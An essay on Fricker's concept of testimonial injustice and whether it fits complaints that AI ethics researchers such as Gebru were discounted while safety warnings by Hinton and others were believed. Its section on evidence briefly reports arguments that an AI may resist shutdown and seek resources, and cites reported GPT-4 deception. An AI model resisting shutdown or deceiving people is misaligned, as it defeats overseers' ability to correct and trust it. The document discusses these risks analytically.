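# Testimonial Injustice as a Charge in Disputes Between AI Ethics and AI Safety

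## What is testimonial injustice, and who are the two sides?

Testimonial injustice is the wrong of giving a speaker less credibility than the evidence warrants because of prejudice about her social identity. The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term, and writers on medicine, law and education have since adopted it. In disputes about artificial intelligence, it bears on the complaint that listeners discounted warnings, many from women and people of colour, about harms AI was already causing, and then believed famous men who warned of human extinction. Some critics make this complaint in Fricker's terms, but more describe something similar without using her concept. Whether the concept fits depends on details of its definition.

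### Fricker's two cases

In *Testimonial Injustice*, the first chapter of *Epistemic Injustice*, Fricker (2007) observes that listeners have to judge on the spot how far to trust a speaker, and that they rely on generalisations about social groups to do so. This need not be wrong, but it becomes a problem when the generalisation is a prejudice. *Testimonial Injustice and the Nature of Epistemic Injustice*, by McWilliams, describes a prejudice, on Fricker's account, as a judgement that resists counter-evidence. An identity prejudice is a prejudice against people as members of a social group, such as a race or gender, and Fricker adds that some ethically bad feeling or motive lies behind this resistance to counter-evidence.

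One of Fricker's two main cases comes from Anthony Minghella's screenplay for *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé, Dickie Greenleaf. Dickie's father dismisses her: "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." Fricker allows that the father may mean well and may not notice that he is using Marge's gender to silence her, but she still considers it testimonial injustice.

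The other case is the trial in Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a young black man in Alabama in 1935, is accused of raping a white girl, Mayella Ewell. His lawyer shows that whoever beat her led with the left fist, and Robinson's left arm is disabled. Then the prosecutor asks why Robinson did odd jobs for her without pay. He answers that he felt sorry for her, and he loses whatever trust the white jurors had in him, because it is taboo in their society for a black man to pity a white woman. They convict him. Fricker insists that the jurors really do believe he is guilty, because prejudice has distorted their judgement.

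Greenleaf doubts Marge's competence, while the jury doubts Robinson's honesty. Pettigrew (2023), in *What is the characteristic wrong of testimonial injustice?*, distinguishes these two kinds of doubt and divides doubts about competence into three. A listener may underrate a speaker's methods, her skill in using them, or the evidence she has been able to gather. A listener could underrate a researcher in any of these ways.

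### Four tests

Fricker's short formula for the central case is "identity-prejudicial credibility deficit". It breaks down into four tests that a real case has to pass:

1. Testimony: someone tells a listener something, in speech or in writing.
2. Deficit: the listener gives her less credibility than the evidence about her reliability warrants.
3. Prejudice: identity prejudice explains the gap.
4. Wrong: the listener thereby wrongs her as a knower, that is, as someone who can pass knowledge on to others.

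The testimony test is usually easy to pass, but prejudice can also stop people from asking the speaker at all. Fricker counts this as "pre-emptive" testimonial injustice, even though there is no statement to misjudge.

The prejudice test rules out most cases. Fricker imagines an ethicist who looks up a man she is talking to, finds him on a list of medical staff and takes him for a doctor. When he criticises a theory in her field, she gives his view little weight. He is in fact an ethicist who works in a medical department. He has suffered a credibility deficit, but Fricker does not call it testimonial injustice because the mistake was innocent. She says the same even if the ethicist's web search was very careless, since carelessness about facts is not contempt for the man. She concedes that this is largely a point about terminology. But it matters for anyone bringing a charge, because a listener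 who misjudged an expert out of ignorance of her field has a defence.

Other philosophers think Fricker's account excuses too many listeners. McWilliams reports Sanford Goldberg's argument that a listener whose evidence all comes from a racist or sexist society may doubt a speaker rationally, and without any prejudice of his own, but still wrong her. Elizabeth Anderson makes a related point about advantaged groups whose members talk mostly to one another, until what outsiders say makes no sense to them. Fricker's remedy, a virtue by which listeners neutralise their prejudices, would do little for a listener who has none. So a critic who accuses an institution or a profession, rather than a particular person, has to decide which account she is relying on, because Fricker's original account requires her to find prejudice in somebody.

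The wrong does not depend on consequences. Pettigrew describes a police officer who dismisses a woman's report of her husband's threats because he thinks women overreact, but sends a patrol anyway because the rules require it. She loses nothing by his disbelief, but he has still wronged her. Fricker and Pettigrew disagree about what the wrong consists in. Fricker thinks the listener treats the speaker as an object, while Pettigrew thinks that misdescribes even Marge's case. But both find a wrong wherever the other three conditions hold. In practice, this test mainly distinguishes disbelief of a person from neglect of a topic, since a topic can get too little attention without anyone having disbelieved the person who raised it.

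Fricker also distinguishes systematic from incidental cases. Racial prejudice affects Tom Robinson in work, law, politics and every other part of his life, so the injustice in the courtroom is connected to the others he suffers, and she calls it systematic. Her incidental cases come from academic life. In one, referees at a science journal have a dogmatic dislike of some research method and mark down everyone who uses it. In the other, scientists at a large conference regard the few philosophers of science present as out of touch and ignore what they say. Fricker counts both as testimonial injustice, and either may ruin a career, but neither prejudice affects its victims in the rest of their lives. The referees' prejudice is not about social identity, so the case fits her broad definition but would fail the prejudice test above.

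Incidental and systematic testimonial injustice are easy to confuse in disputes between research fields. An engineer who dismisses a sociologist because he thinks sociology is soft commits an incidental injustice at most, but if he dismisses her because she is a black woman, the injustice is systematic. He may do both at once, and the two look alike to an observer. *Epistemic Injustice or Epistemic Oppression?* (Catala, 2024) argues that systematic and incidental cases lie on a continuum.

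### An illustration in numbers

An invented example shows what the deficit test measures. A listener thinks a claim is 20% likely to be true. A speaker then affirms it, and in the past she has affirmed 80% of true claims of this sort and 20% of false ones. Out of 100 such claims, 20 are true and she affirms 16 of them, while 80 are false and she affirms 16 of those too. Half of the claims she affirms are true, so after hearing her, the listener should think the claim is 50% likely to be true.

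If prejudice instead makes him think she affirms 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones, he expects her to affirm 12 of the 20 true claims and 32 of the 80 false ones. Since 12 of those 44 claims are true, he gives a claim she affirms only about a 27% chance of being true.

| Listener | Belief before | Rates he credits her with (true claims, false claims) | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprejudiced | 20% | 80%, 20% | 50% |
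| Prejudiced | 20% | 60%, 40% | 27% |
| Unprejudiced, but doubtful of the claim | 2% | 80%, 20% | 8% |

The doubtful listener ends up far less confident than the prejudiced one, but he has done the speaker no injustice. Her testimony should multiply any listener's starting odds by four (80 divided by 20), and the doubtful listener multiplied his by four. The prejudiced listener multiplied his by only one and a half. Disbelief alone therefore does not prove a credibility deficit. A listener can also believe a speaker and still give her too little credibility. Pettigrew imagines a visitor to Glasgow who gets directions from a woman wearing a mountaineering society's badge. The visitor's evidence supports 99% confidence that she is right, but he stops at 90% because she is a woman.

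People in real disputes don't have figures like these, and Fricker herself doubts that there is any precise science of how much credibility a speaker deserves. In practice, we can instead ask how the same listener would have judged the same claim from a man with the same record. But this comparison doesn't test the listener's starting estimate. If he starts at 2% because he has spent years discounting other people like the speaker, those earlier credibility deficits are already reflected in that figure, and a fair response to today's testimony won't reveal them.

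### Missing concepts, withheld testimony and excess credibility

Fricker uses the term "hermeneutical injustice" for the disadvantage people face when they lack shared concepts for understanding or explaining their own experience because their group had little part in making those concepts. Her standard example, which Catala retells, is sexual harassment before the phrase existed. A woman who tried to complain had only other people's terms, such as "harmless flirting", which described something else. Her listener might have believed she was honest and still not understood what she was telling him.

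Speakers may also hold back. In *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing* (2011), Kristie Dotson called this testimonial smothering, in which a speaker cuts her testimony down to what she thinks her audience can take in. Dotson sets three conditions, which *'Testimonial Throttling' and Epistemic Injustice* quotes. The content must be unsafe or risky to voice, the audience must have shown the speaker that it cannot handle that content, and this failure must follow, or appear to follow, from a harmful kind of ignorance. Warman (2021), in *Testimonial Smothering and Domestic Violence Disclosure in Clinical Contexts*, uses the idea to explain why some patients do not tell clinicians about abuse at home. Smothering is hard to document because it leaves no rejected warning in the record, and people keep quiet for many other reasons.

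The grievance about AI is also partly that some speakers were believed too much. Fricker calls this credibility excess and denies that it is normally testimonial injustice. She argues that each speaker should get as much credibility as the evidence supports, and that there is no fixed supply to share out. She also argues that thinking too highly of someone's word does not insult him as a knower. In 1998 she had written as if excess and deficit were both injustices, but she changed her mind. She keeps one exception, for a member of a ruling elite whom everyone has flattered since childhood until he can no longer take criticism. She thinks the accumulated flattery has wronged him, though no single compliment did.

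Emmalon Davis disagrees. In her view, a listener can wrong a speaker by crediting her too much because of a stereotype, as when a class trusts an Asian-American student's answer to a maths problem because of who is giving it. But this wrongs the person whom listeners overrate, and hardly anyone complains about AI on behalf of the famous men. José Medina's objection is closer to the complaints about AI. He holds that credibility judgements are comparative, so an excess for one speaker tends to bring a deficit for those who contradict him. The Alabama trial fits his argument, since jurors who believe Mayella Ewell too readily are thereby disbelieving Tom Robinson, and Fricker herself describes the trial as a zero-sum contest. Jennifer Lackey, as Pettigrew reports, goes further, holding that a listener can wrong a woman whom he believes exactly as much as he should, if he would have believed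 a man more than he should.

If Fricker is right, proof that people overrated the men who warned of extinction would not show how they treated anyone else. If Medina is right, it would be part of the case for testimonial injustice. On Lackey's view, a critic might not need to show a credibility deficit at all. Medina seems most persuasive where two speakers contradict each other, as at a trial. But two warnings about different dangers can both be true, so a listener can believe both.

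### AI ethics and AI safety

Most papers on AI that cite Fricker are about injustice that AI systems cause or spread, not disputes among researchers. For instance, *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) describes models that repeat the prejudices in their training data, and *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI* (Mollema, 2025) classifies harms of this kind.

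The dispute is between two research communities, AI ethics and AI safety. AI ethics focuses mainly on present social harms of AI, such as discrimination, surveillance and labour exploitation. It draws on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology, and since 2018 it has had two main conferences, FAccT and AIES. AI safety focuses mainly on catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe). In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace AI safety to the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky and stress the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, and much of its work appears in preprints and blog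 posts.

The two communities mostly ignore each other. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had a language model score 3,555 papers from both and classed 95.4% of them as disengaged from the other field. Only 32 papers confronted the other field outright, 1.48% of those from AI ethics and 0.34% of those from AI safety. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 conference papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community.

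Many researchers nevertheless fit neither label. Roytburg and Miller classified 51% of authors with at least two papers in their collection as "mixed". That figure is probably too high, because they sorted authors by keywords and counted anyone who used a single term from the other side's list as mixed. But the fields do share problems, such as explaining what a model is doing and stopping people from misusing it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also warn against the caricatures that all safety researchers care mainly about the far future and that all ethics researchers deny that AI is capable of much.

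## Who says warnings about AI harms were unfairly discounted, and do the cases fit the concept?

Most people who say that warnings about AI harms were unfairly discounted are researchers describing how employers, colleagues and reporters treated them, and they do not mention Fricker. Their complaints combine several kinds of treatment that are distinct under the concept of testimonial injustice: disbelieving someone, ranking her concern below another, ignoring it, and punishing her for raising it. Of these, only disbelief is plainly a credibility deficit.

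The complaints also assume that the two sides differ demographically. Schneier and Sanders (2023), in *AI Risks*, contrasted "doomsayers", including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with "reformers" such as Safiya Noble and Rumman Chowdhury, who had warned for years about inequities in AI. They noted that many leading reformers are women, people of colour or LGBTQ, though they admitted "we don't have a census". If they are right, the charge is hard to test, because identity and subject matter go together. A listener who neglects discrimination as a topic will mostly be neglecting women and people of colour, whether or not he is prejudiced against them.

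### Amazon and the face-analysis audit

Early in 2019, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, both black women, published an audit that covered Rekognition, Amazon's face-analysis software. According to Quartz's *AI experts are calling on Amazon to stop selling facial recognition*, the software mistook women of colour for men 31% of the time and made no errors on white men. Matt Wood of Amazon called the work misleading. In his reply, *Thoughts on recent research paper and associated article on Amazon Rekognition*, carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he objected that the auditors had tested facial analysis, which is a separate tool from facial recognition, used to match one face with another, and that their results did not reflect Amazon's own extensive testing.

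In *Race and Gender* (2019), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru described Amazon's response as an attempt to discredit two black women. She and Margaret Mitchell, her colleague at Google, drafted a public letter defending the auditors. The 78 scientists who signed it included Bengio, one of the men whom Schneier and Sanders later called doomsayers.

In this case, Wood did publicly reject a researcher's finding. He may not have privately disbelieved it, since a company has reasons to deny a fault in its product even when its staff know the fault is real. He gave technical grounds, and Gebru infers prejudice from a wider pattern of exclusion in the industry. A year earlier, she and Buolamwini had published a similar audit, in which commercial systems misclassified up to about 35% of darker-skinned women and under 1% of lighter-skinned men. Microsoft and IBM, two of the three companies they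 tested, released new versions within six months. Two firms therefore acted on the kind of finding that Amazon rejected, and it came from black women both times. This doesn't clear Amazon of prejudice, but the auditors' identity cannot be the whole explanation. Amazon was also selling its software to the police, which may have given it another reason to reject the finding.

### Gebru's exit from Google

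Gebru joined Google in 2018 to lead its Ethical AI team with Mitchell. In autumn 2020 she and Mitchell, with the linguist Emily Bender and others, wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a survey of the known risks of large language models, the text-generating systems behind today's chatbots. It covered the energy used to train these models and the difficulty of knowing what biases exist in the huge collections of text they are trained on.

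Google's account comes from an email by Jeff Dean, its head of research, which Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces in full. Dean wrote that the authors had given internal reviewers one day's notice, when the company required two weeks, and had submitted the paper without waiting for feedback. According to Dean, the reviewers then decided the paper fell below Google's standard because it left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He said Gebru wrote that she would leave unless she was told whom he and his colleagues had consulted and exactly what they had said. Dean said Google accepted her resignation.

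Gebru says Google fired her. By her account, she had told the company's publicity and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and had sent a draft to more than thirty researchers. Then a vice-president, Megan Kacholia, gave her about a week to retract it or remove the Google employees' names. Gebru was not allowed to read the objections herself, so her manager read them to her from a confidential document. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) reports, based on Gebru's recollection and notes, that the document described the paper as casual about some topics and too bleak about the technology. Gebru sent a six-page response, and Kacholia replied by asking her to confirm the retraction.

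Gebru then offered to remove her name if Google explained who had reviewed the paper and how, and made future reviews more open. Otherwise, she would leave after a transition period. The same day, she wrote to a mailing list for women at Google Brain, the company's main AI lab, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices". Kacholia rejected the offer and ended Gebru's employment at once, citing parts of that email as behaviour unfit for a manager.

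The managers apparently did not underrate Gebru's credibility on the facts in the paper. Dean allowed that it "surveyed valid concerns", according to Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023). They disputed her judgement about which research to cover and whether the paper gave a fair picture. They had little basis for overruling her on this. Dean had earlier told Gebru that the subject was not his area of expertise, and a conference on fairness and technology later accepted the paper. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that it had 128 citations, and that the criticism did not sound like criticism of experts in their own field. Still, missing citations are a common complaint, and a reviewer can make it without underrating anyone. The managers' remedy was unusual, because authors normally respond to such complaints by revising.

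There is some evidence of prejudice, though most of it concerns matters other than language models. When Gebru was due to become a manager, someone senior asked whether she knew she could be fired. She says she checked with everyone else who had become a manager at her level, and nobody had asked them. This comes close to the deficit test's comparison between the speaker and a man with the same record, but it rests on Gebru's word and concerns her fitness to manage. Gebru and Mitchell had also circulated a document in 2019 asserting that senior managers dismissed observations about inequality as "temper tantrums". If this is accurate, the managers clearly gave the speakers too little credibility, and the phrase carries a stereotype about women, but the testimony they dismissed was about life at Google rather than AI.

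Simonite sets out several other explanations. Google had begun to use language models in its search engine, and one employee said that resistance to critical research grew as it got closer to search and advertising. Others suspected a turf battle with ethics teams that had closer ties to the product groups. Some colleagues found Gebru too confrontational, and Google said managers had held back details of the review because they feared she would spread them within the company. After she left, according to the researcher Nicholas Carlini, company lawyers also changed a paper on language models by other researchers, toning down the problems it reported and removing references to Google's own technology.

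Gebru's case stands out because she had little chance to work through managers' objections, as researchers usually could. This may have been because of her race and gender, or because she had a record of challenging management about diversity. The two explanations are hard to separate, since she was outspoken partly because she felt that, as a black woman, she had to be.

By mid-December 2020, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 others had made a different charge, signing a petition that described Gebru's dismissal as "an act of retaliation". Retaliation does not require disbelief, since managers may punish a critic because they find her credible and expect others to. Gebru's exit could be a serious wrong without being testimonial injustice. Kacholia's complaint about the email suggests that Google was punishing her for speaking.

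People can also believe a warning and not act on it. Mitchell told Simonite that during her earlier work at Google, "people really appreciated what I was saying, and then nothing happened". Google fired her in February 2021, accusing her of taking confidential documents.

A meeting in September 2020 may be another case of testimonial injustice. Forty Google employees met to discuss the future of large language models, and nobody invited Gebru's team. If prejudice was the reason, this was what Fricker calls "pre-emptive" testimonial injustice. But two other teams working on responsible AI did attend, so the organisers were willing to hear about ethics. They may have been prejudiced against Gebru's unusually diverse team, or may have preferred advice from people with closer ties to the business.

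In all of this, the listeners were managers at Google. Neither account gives any part to AI safety researchers or to warnings of extinction.

### Hinton's ranking

In May 2023, Hinton left Google after a decade to speak freely about the danger that AI would outsmart people and take control. Jake Tapper asked him on CNN (2023) whether he wished he had done more to support earlier whistleblowers such as Gebru. Hinton answered that their concerns were "rather different" from his and that it is easier to speak out after leaving. He added that their concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as that danger.

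According to Rolling Stone India, when the magazine asked whether he stood by this, he said he believed that digital intelligence might become much smarter than humans and replace them as the "apex intelligence", and that this possibility was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. But he also said that "bias and discrimination are happening now and need to be confronted urgently".

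This is a ranking that treats the harms as real. A listener can believe everything Gebru wrote and still rank them below takeover. Suppose, to use invented figures, that he is certain AI systems discriminate and gives takeover a 5% chance. He will consider takeover the greater threat if he thinks it would be more than twenty times as bad as the discrimination, and he may think it would kill everyone.

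But people also testify about how serious a danger is, and a listener can give that judgement too little weight. After an AI conference in 2016, Gebru wrote on Facebook that she was "not worried about machines taking over the world" but about groupthink, insularity and arrogance among AI researchers. Her ranking of the dangers and Hinton's can't both be right. If he gave hers less weight than her expertise deserved because she is a black woman, he did her a testimonial injustice, even though he agreed that discrimination was real. He might have underrated her knowledge of how much damage discrimination does, or her opinion of how likely a takeover is.

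Nothing in his statements shows that he did either. He told the magazine that he had no interactions with Gebru at Google, so he may never have considered her ranking. He had spent decades working on the technology, and may trust his own judgement over that of most colleagues, including men. He said nothing against her competence or honesty. To support the charge, a critic would need some evidence that he would have taken the same ranking more seriously from a man with Gebru's record.

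Hinton's silence in 2020 is a separate matter. Mitchell told Fortune (2023) that she was upset he had not spoken out while he held a position of power at Google, especially after Gebru's exit. Hinton says that colleagues he knew well and trusted had conflicting views about her exit. He could have stayed silent without disbelieving Gebru, and since those colleagues disagreed, some of them presumably took her side. Still, he relied on people he already knew, and Gebru was not among them. On an account like Anderson's, though not on Fricker's, that reliance might have wronged her even if he was not prejudiced.

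### Whittaker's comparison

Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, helped organise Google employees against a military contract before leaving the company in 2019. She says Google forced her out, but Google says she chose to go. Within days of Hinton's interview, she called his media appearances an "autumn-years redemption tour" and said he had not shown up when Gebru, Mitchell and others were taking risks (Fast Company, *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*). She said the people who had spoken out earliest, and with the most grounded concerns, were generally women, particularly black women and women of colour. She found it notable who seemed easy to ignore, and whose warnings were met with "finally we're hearing it from the father, so it must be true".

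The remark about "the father" describes a credibility excess. According to Whittaker, people believed Hinton because of his status as a founder of the field. On Medina's view, but not Fricker's, this excess might in itself wrong the women who had spoken earlier, at least on the question of which danger is worse, because believing Hinton on that question means disbelieving Gebru.

The comparison is less direct than it sounds, because Hinton was warning about machines taking control, while the women had warned about bias, surveillance and corporate power. His story was also more newsworthy. The New York Times put him on its front page under the headline "He Warns of Risks of AI He Helped Create", and listeners have good reason to take notice when a man speaks against his own life's work. But the same reason should have counted in favour of Gebru and Whittaker, who had spoken against their employer's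 interests while they still worked there.

That leaves fame, which depends partly on prejudice. If a field has underrated women for decades, few of them will be famous enough for the front page. A reporter who chooses whom to feature by fame alone then passes on other people's credibility deficits without adding one of his own.

Whittaker also objected to Hinton's use of the word "existential". She took him to mean that present harms were not existential "to me", a rich man with investments in AI start-ups. Hinton had used it for threats to humanity as a whole, its usual sense in AI safety, while she was thinking of the people AI already hurts. Whittaker had no difficulty explaining what she meant, which counts against calling this hermeneutical injustice, even though a different community gave the word its technical meaning.

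### Rolling Stone's pattern

In August 2023, Rolling Stone covered this pattern in profiles of Gebru, Buolamwini, Noble, Chowdhury and Seeta Peña Gangadharan, a professor at the London School of Economics. It asked what would have happened if people had listened to Gebru. The profiles make a good case that these women warned early. Noble, for example, published a book in 2018 on racism in search results, after years of research that began when she searched for "Black girls" and found pornography.

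The article contains much less about anyone disbelieving them. When Buolamwini started her research, people often asked why she was focused on black women, and she would ask why nobody asked the same of researchers who studied white men. The people asking doubted that the topic mattered, not that her results were true. Some powerful people did listen. President Biden invited Buolamwini to a private discussion of AI risks, and Twitter hired Chowdhury to run its ethics team, although Elon Musk got rid of the team after buying the company.

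The article also suggests a rival explanation, that governments acted only once the harms could reach the broader population. Officials who ignore a harm because it falls on black people commit a grave injustice, but their prejudice is against the victims, and they might have ignored a white man who reported the same harm. Moritz Hardt's experience gives this some support. Hardt, who helped found a workshop on fairness in machine learning in 2014, told Simonite that "people thought it was silly to work on this". So men who raised the subject also faced dismissal, though women may well have faced more.

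Gebru had described a different problem in 2019, writing that institutions were taking up the ideas of people from marginalised communities and leaving out the people themselves. When Stanford announced an institute for human-centred AI, the institute's website initially listed 121 professors, none of them black. Institutions that borrow people's ideas in this way deny them credit and influence without disbelieving them.

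Chowdhury told Rolling Stone that people who fear extinction tend to be rich enough, white enough or male enough to escape structural inequality, so they worry about other things. She may be right about why they chose their subject. But anyone who disbelieved them for this reason would be discounting their testimony because of race, gender and income, which is the practice criticized in the article.

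### Explicit uses of Fricker

Few writers apply Fricker's concept to the people who work on AI rather than to AI systems. Mollema's list is mainly about machines, but it includes the exclusion of the global South from AI governance.

*Research in the Wild* (Kherroubi Garcia, 2026) comes closer to the dispute. It is a series of posts towards a paper that was still in draft in April 2026. Kherroubi Garcia argues that people who challenge the dominant narratives and practices of AI all suffer forms of epistemic injustice and organise through "epistemic activism". Kherroubi Garcia calls them "AI subalterns", after the Marxist thinker Antonio Gramsci's word for people under the power of a dominant class.

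Kherroubi Garcia attributes the injustice to "epistemic authorities", mainly technology executives whose predictions make headlines. This is largely a complaint about credibility excess. The injustice described is hermeneutical, because executives produce so much jargon and speculation that most people can only take their word for it. Fricker's term covers people who lack a concept they need, so applying it to people with too many confusing concepts stretches it. Kherroubi Garcia includes "AI safety" among the confusing terms but does not direct the argument at safety researchers.

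Three graduate students, Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026), apply the concept most directly in *Abstracted Away*. They recorded 16 hours of discussion about their own experiences over six months, looked for common themes and wrote up three episodes. Citing Fricker, they conclude that critical scholars of AI suffer testimonial injustice when colleagues dismiss them as insufficiently "technical", or their concerns as naive or emotional. They accuse the culture of computational AI research in general, not AI safety.

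Their evidence for a credibility deficit is indirect. As an example, they say they worried about seeming naive when they questioned whether certain AI technologies were necessary. Mentors had also warned them against becoming "merely" the "ethics person" in their fields. This shows that they and their mentors expected colleagues to discount them, which is weaker evidence than a dismissal would be. If they held back as a result, Dotson's testimonial smothering may describe their situation better, provided their colleagues had already shown that they could not take in such criticism.

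Prejudice against people who are not "technical" is also prejudice about disciplines. Fricker would call it incidental unless it is connected to something like race or gender. Raman and colleagues argue that it is, citing earlier studies in which researchers from minoritised communities had their work dismissed disproportionately often. Three people's recollections are not enough to establish how common that is.

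## How have AI safety researchers replied, and does the evidence support them?

AI safety researchers have mostly answered complaints that resemble testimonial injustice rather than the charge itself. They argue that attention to existential risk does not reduce attention to present harms, that the two sides disagree about evidence, not about who is speaking, and that most of the hostility comes from AI ethics. Some also accuse critics of dismissing safety researchers because of who they are.

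### Whether attention is zero-sum

The crowding-out claim is that attention to existential risk takes attention or resources away from present AI harms. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, argue that extinction makes headlines, so people give it disproportionate weight and neglect algorithmic bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. They also appeal to "epistemic justice", meaning fairness in producing knowledge and assigning credibility. But they do not discuss Fricker, and they object more to the narrowness of a Western, utilitarian philosophy than to anyone disbelieving a particular speaker.

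Olle Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, replies in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) that warnings of extinction draw attention away from present harms if the two fields share a fixed pool of attention, but that the warnings might also enlarge the pool. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a month on AI risks, 80 of them about present harms (the figures are invented). If the total rises to 200, split evenly between present harms and extinction, present harms gain 20 articles while their share falls from 80% to 50%. An ethics researcher who said her field had lost ground and a safety researcher who said it had grown could then both be right.

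Häggström relies partly on a 2023 study by Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the safety side. Grunewald looked at what happened to AI ethics after two open letters about the dangers of advanced AI drew wide coverage in spring 2023. President Biden's executive order that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. In August, the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with a 2021 grant of $0.57 million over five years. Grunewald also modelled Google searches and found that interest in existential risk mostly had no clear effect on interest in ethics topics and advocates, though it seemed to reduce interest in copyright and increase interest in the Algorithmic Justice League by similar amounts. In the critics' favour, he found that three of the four roundtables on risk at the British government's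 AI Safety Summit in November 2023 dealt with subjects related to existential risk.

These figures cannot show what would have happened without the warnings. ChatGPT had increased interest in all AI issues, so ethics organisations might have gained even more if nobody had mentioned extinction. Foundations also take months to decide on grants, so the data, which stop in 2023, may miss later effects on funding.

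Experiments avoid the first problem. Daniel Friedrich surveyed 82 people (students, according to the abstract published by BlueDot Impact). Those asked about AI safety before AI ethics expressed more support for policies against AI bias than those asked in the opposite order. But the sample was small, and answering a few questions is very different from seeing months of news coverage.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three much larger experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its present harms and one about its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that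 the groups' headlines would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third and largest experiment did not reproduce the drop.

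This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people care much less about discrimination, at least in the short run. But participants can rate every danger highly, whereas editors have limited space and ministers have limited time. Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings and measured support for policies, but their article tests the distraction hypothesis only on the ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that their result leaves open the effect on funding, agenda-setting and regulation. In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" reduce attention to present ones.

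Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, go further and call the claim "largely unsupported". As they reconstruct it, the claim is that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms by increasing investment in AI, letting executives dominate policy debates, helping companies steer discussion towards the future and leading politicians to legislate for it. They find little evidence that such talk causes any of these four effects. For instance, they think ChatGPT explains the surge in investment better. They concede that some distraction is possible. They take much of their evidence about distraction from Grunewald, so their conclusion does not independently confirm his. Uuk also works at the Future of Life Institute, which published one of the two open letters.

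Proof that no crowding out had occurred would not refute the charge of testimonial injustice, because the studies measure how much attention a topic gets, while a credibility deficit is about how far a listener trusts a speaker. A foundation could triple its spending on algorithmic bias and still take a man's word about it over a woman's. Crowding out could also happen without any credibility deficit, if editors believed the warnings about bias but expected stories about extinction to sell more newspapers. Some people who have made the crowding-out claim have suffered no obvious prejudice. Swoboda and colleagues list Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, among them.

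### Whether the dispute is about evidence

Häggström thinks the more important question is whether the existential risk is real. Whittaker has called it a "ghost story". If she is right, he says, there is a strong case for spending AI safety money elsewhere, but if she is wrong, attempts to silence AI safety are misguided. On this view, people took Hinton's warning seriously mainly because there were good arguments for it, rather than because of his fame or sex.

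Häggström's own argument has three premises: a machine far better than humans at whatever it takes to gain power can be built, this may happen soon, and the machine's goals may conflict with human welfare unless its builders take great care. He bases the last premise on the idea that almost any goal is compatible with high intelligence, and that an AI with almost any goal has reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources. He admits that this is not proven. He thinks critics in AI ethics rarely explain where the argument goes wrong.

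Some sceptics do explain their doubts. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) objects that after sixty years of predictions, neither recursive self-improvement (AI repeatedly making itself more capable) nor strategic misalignment has appeared, while AI is already putting people out of work and concentrating power. On misalignment, Häggström had already pointed to signs that GPT-4 could deceive and manipulate people, citing much-discussed examples involving insider trading and a CAPTCHA (a test meant to tell humans from machines). He called these isolated and relatively harmless, but feared that a larger model might learn to deceive people systematically in pursuit of a hidden goal.

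Even conclusive evidence of existential risk would not show that listeners weighed other people's testimony fairly. A juror who rightly believes one witness may still disbelieve another because she is black. Likewise, Hinton could be right about AI takeover even if Google's managers were prejudiced against Gebru.

A better rejoinder from the AI ethics side is that some of the evidence about AI is testimony, including testimony about how much damage discrimination does. If prejudice leads a listener to give that testimony too little credibility, it will also affect his ranking of the dangers, even though the ranking will look like a neutral judgement about evidence. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a paper on hermeneutical injustice, makes a related point about the global South. It questions whether existential risk is the most important danger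 and argues that people need to ask whose livelihoods are at stake. The rejoinder is a reason to check how listeners arrived at their ranking, but it doesn't show that the ranking is wrong.

If listeners were simply following expert opinion, the famous warnings should roughly represent what experts think. A University College London survey suggests that the warnings do not represent what worries most AI researchers. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the team asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3.4% of the 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk, while 10.6% mentioned malicious use and 8.8% misinformation. Another 4.0% mentioned the alignment and control of AI, which is close to the same worry.

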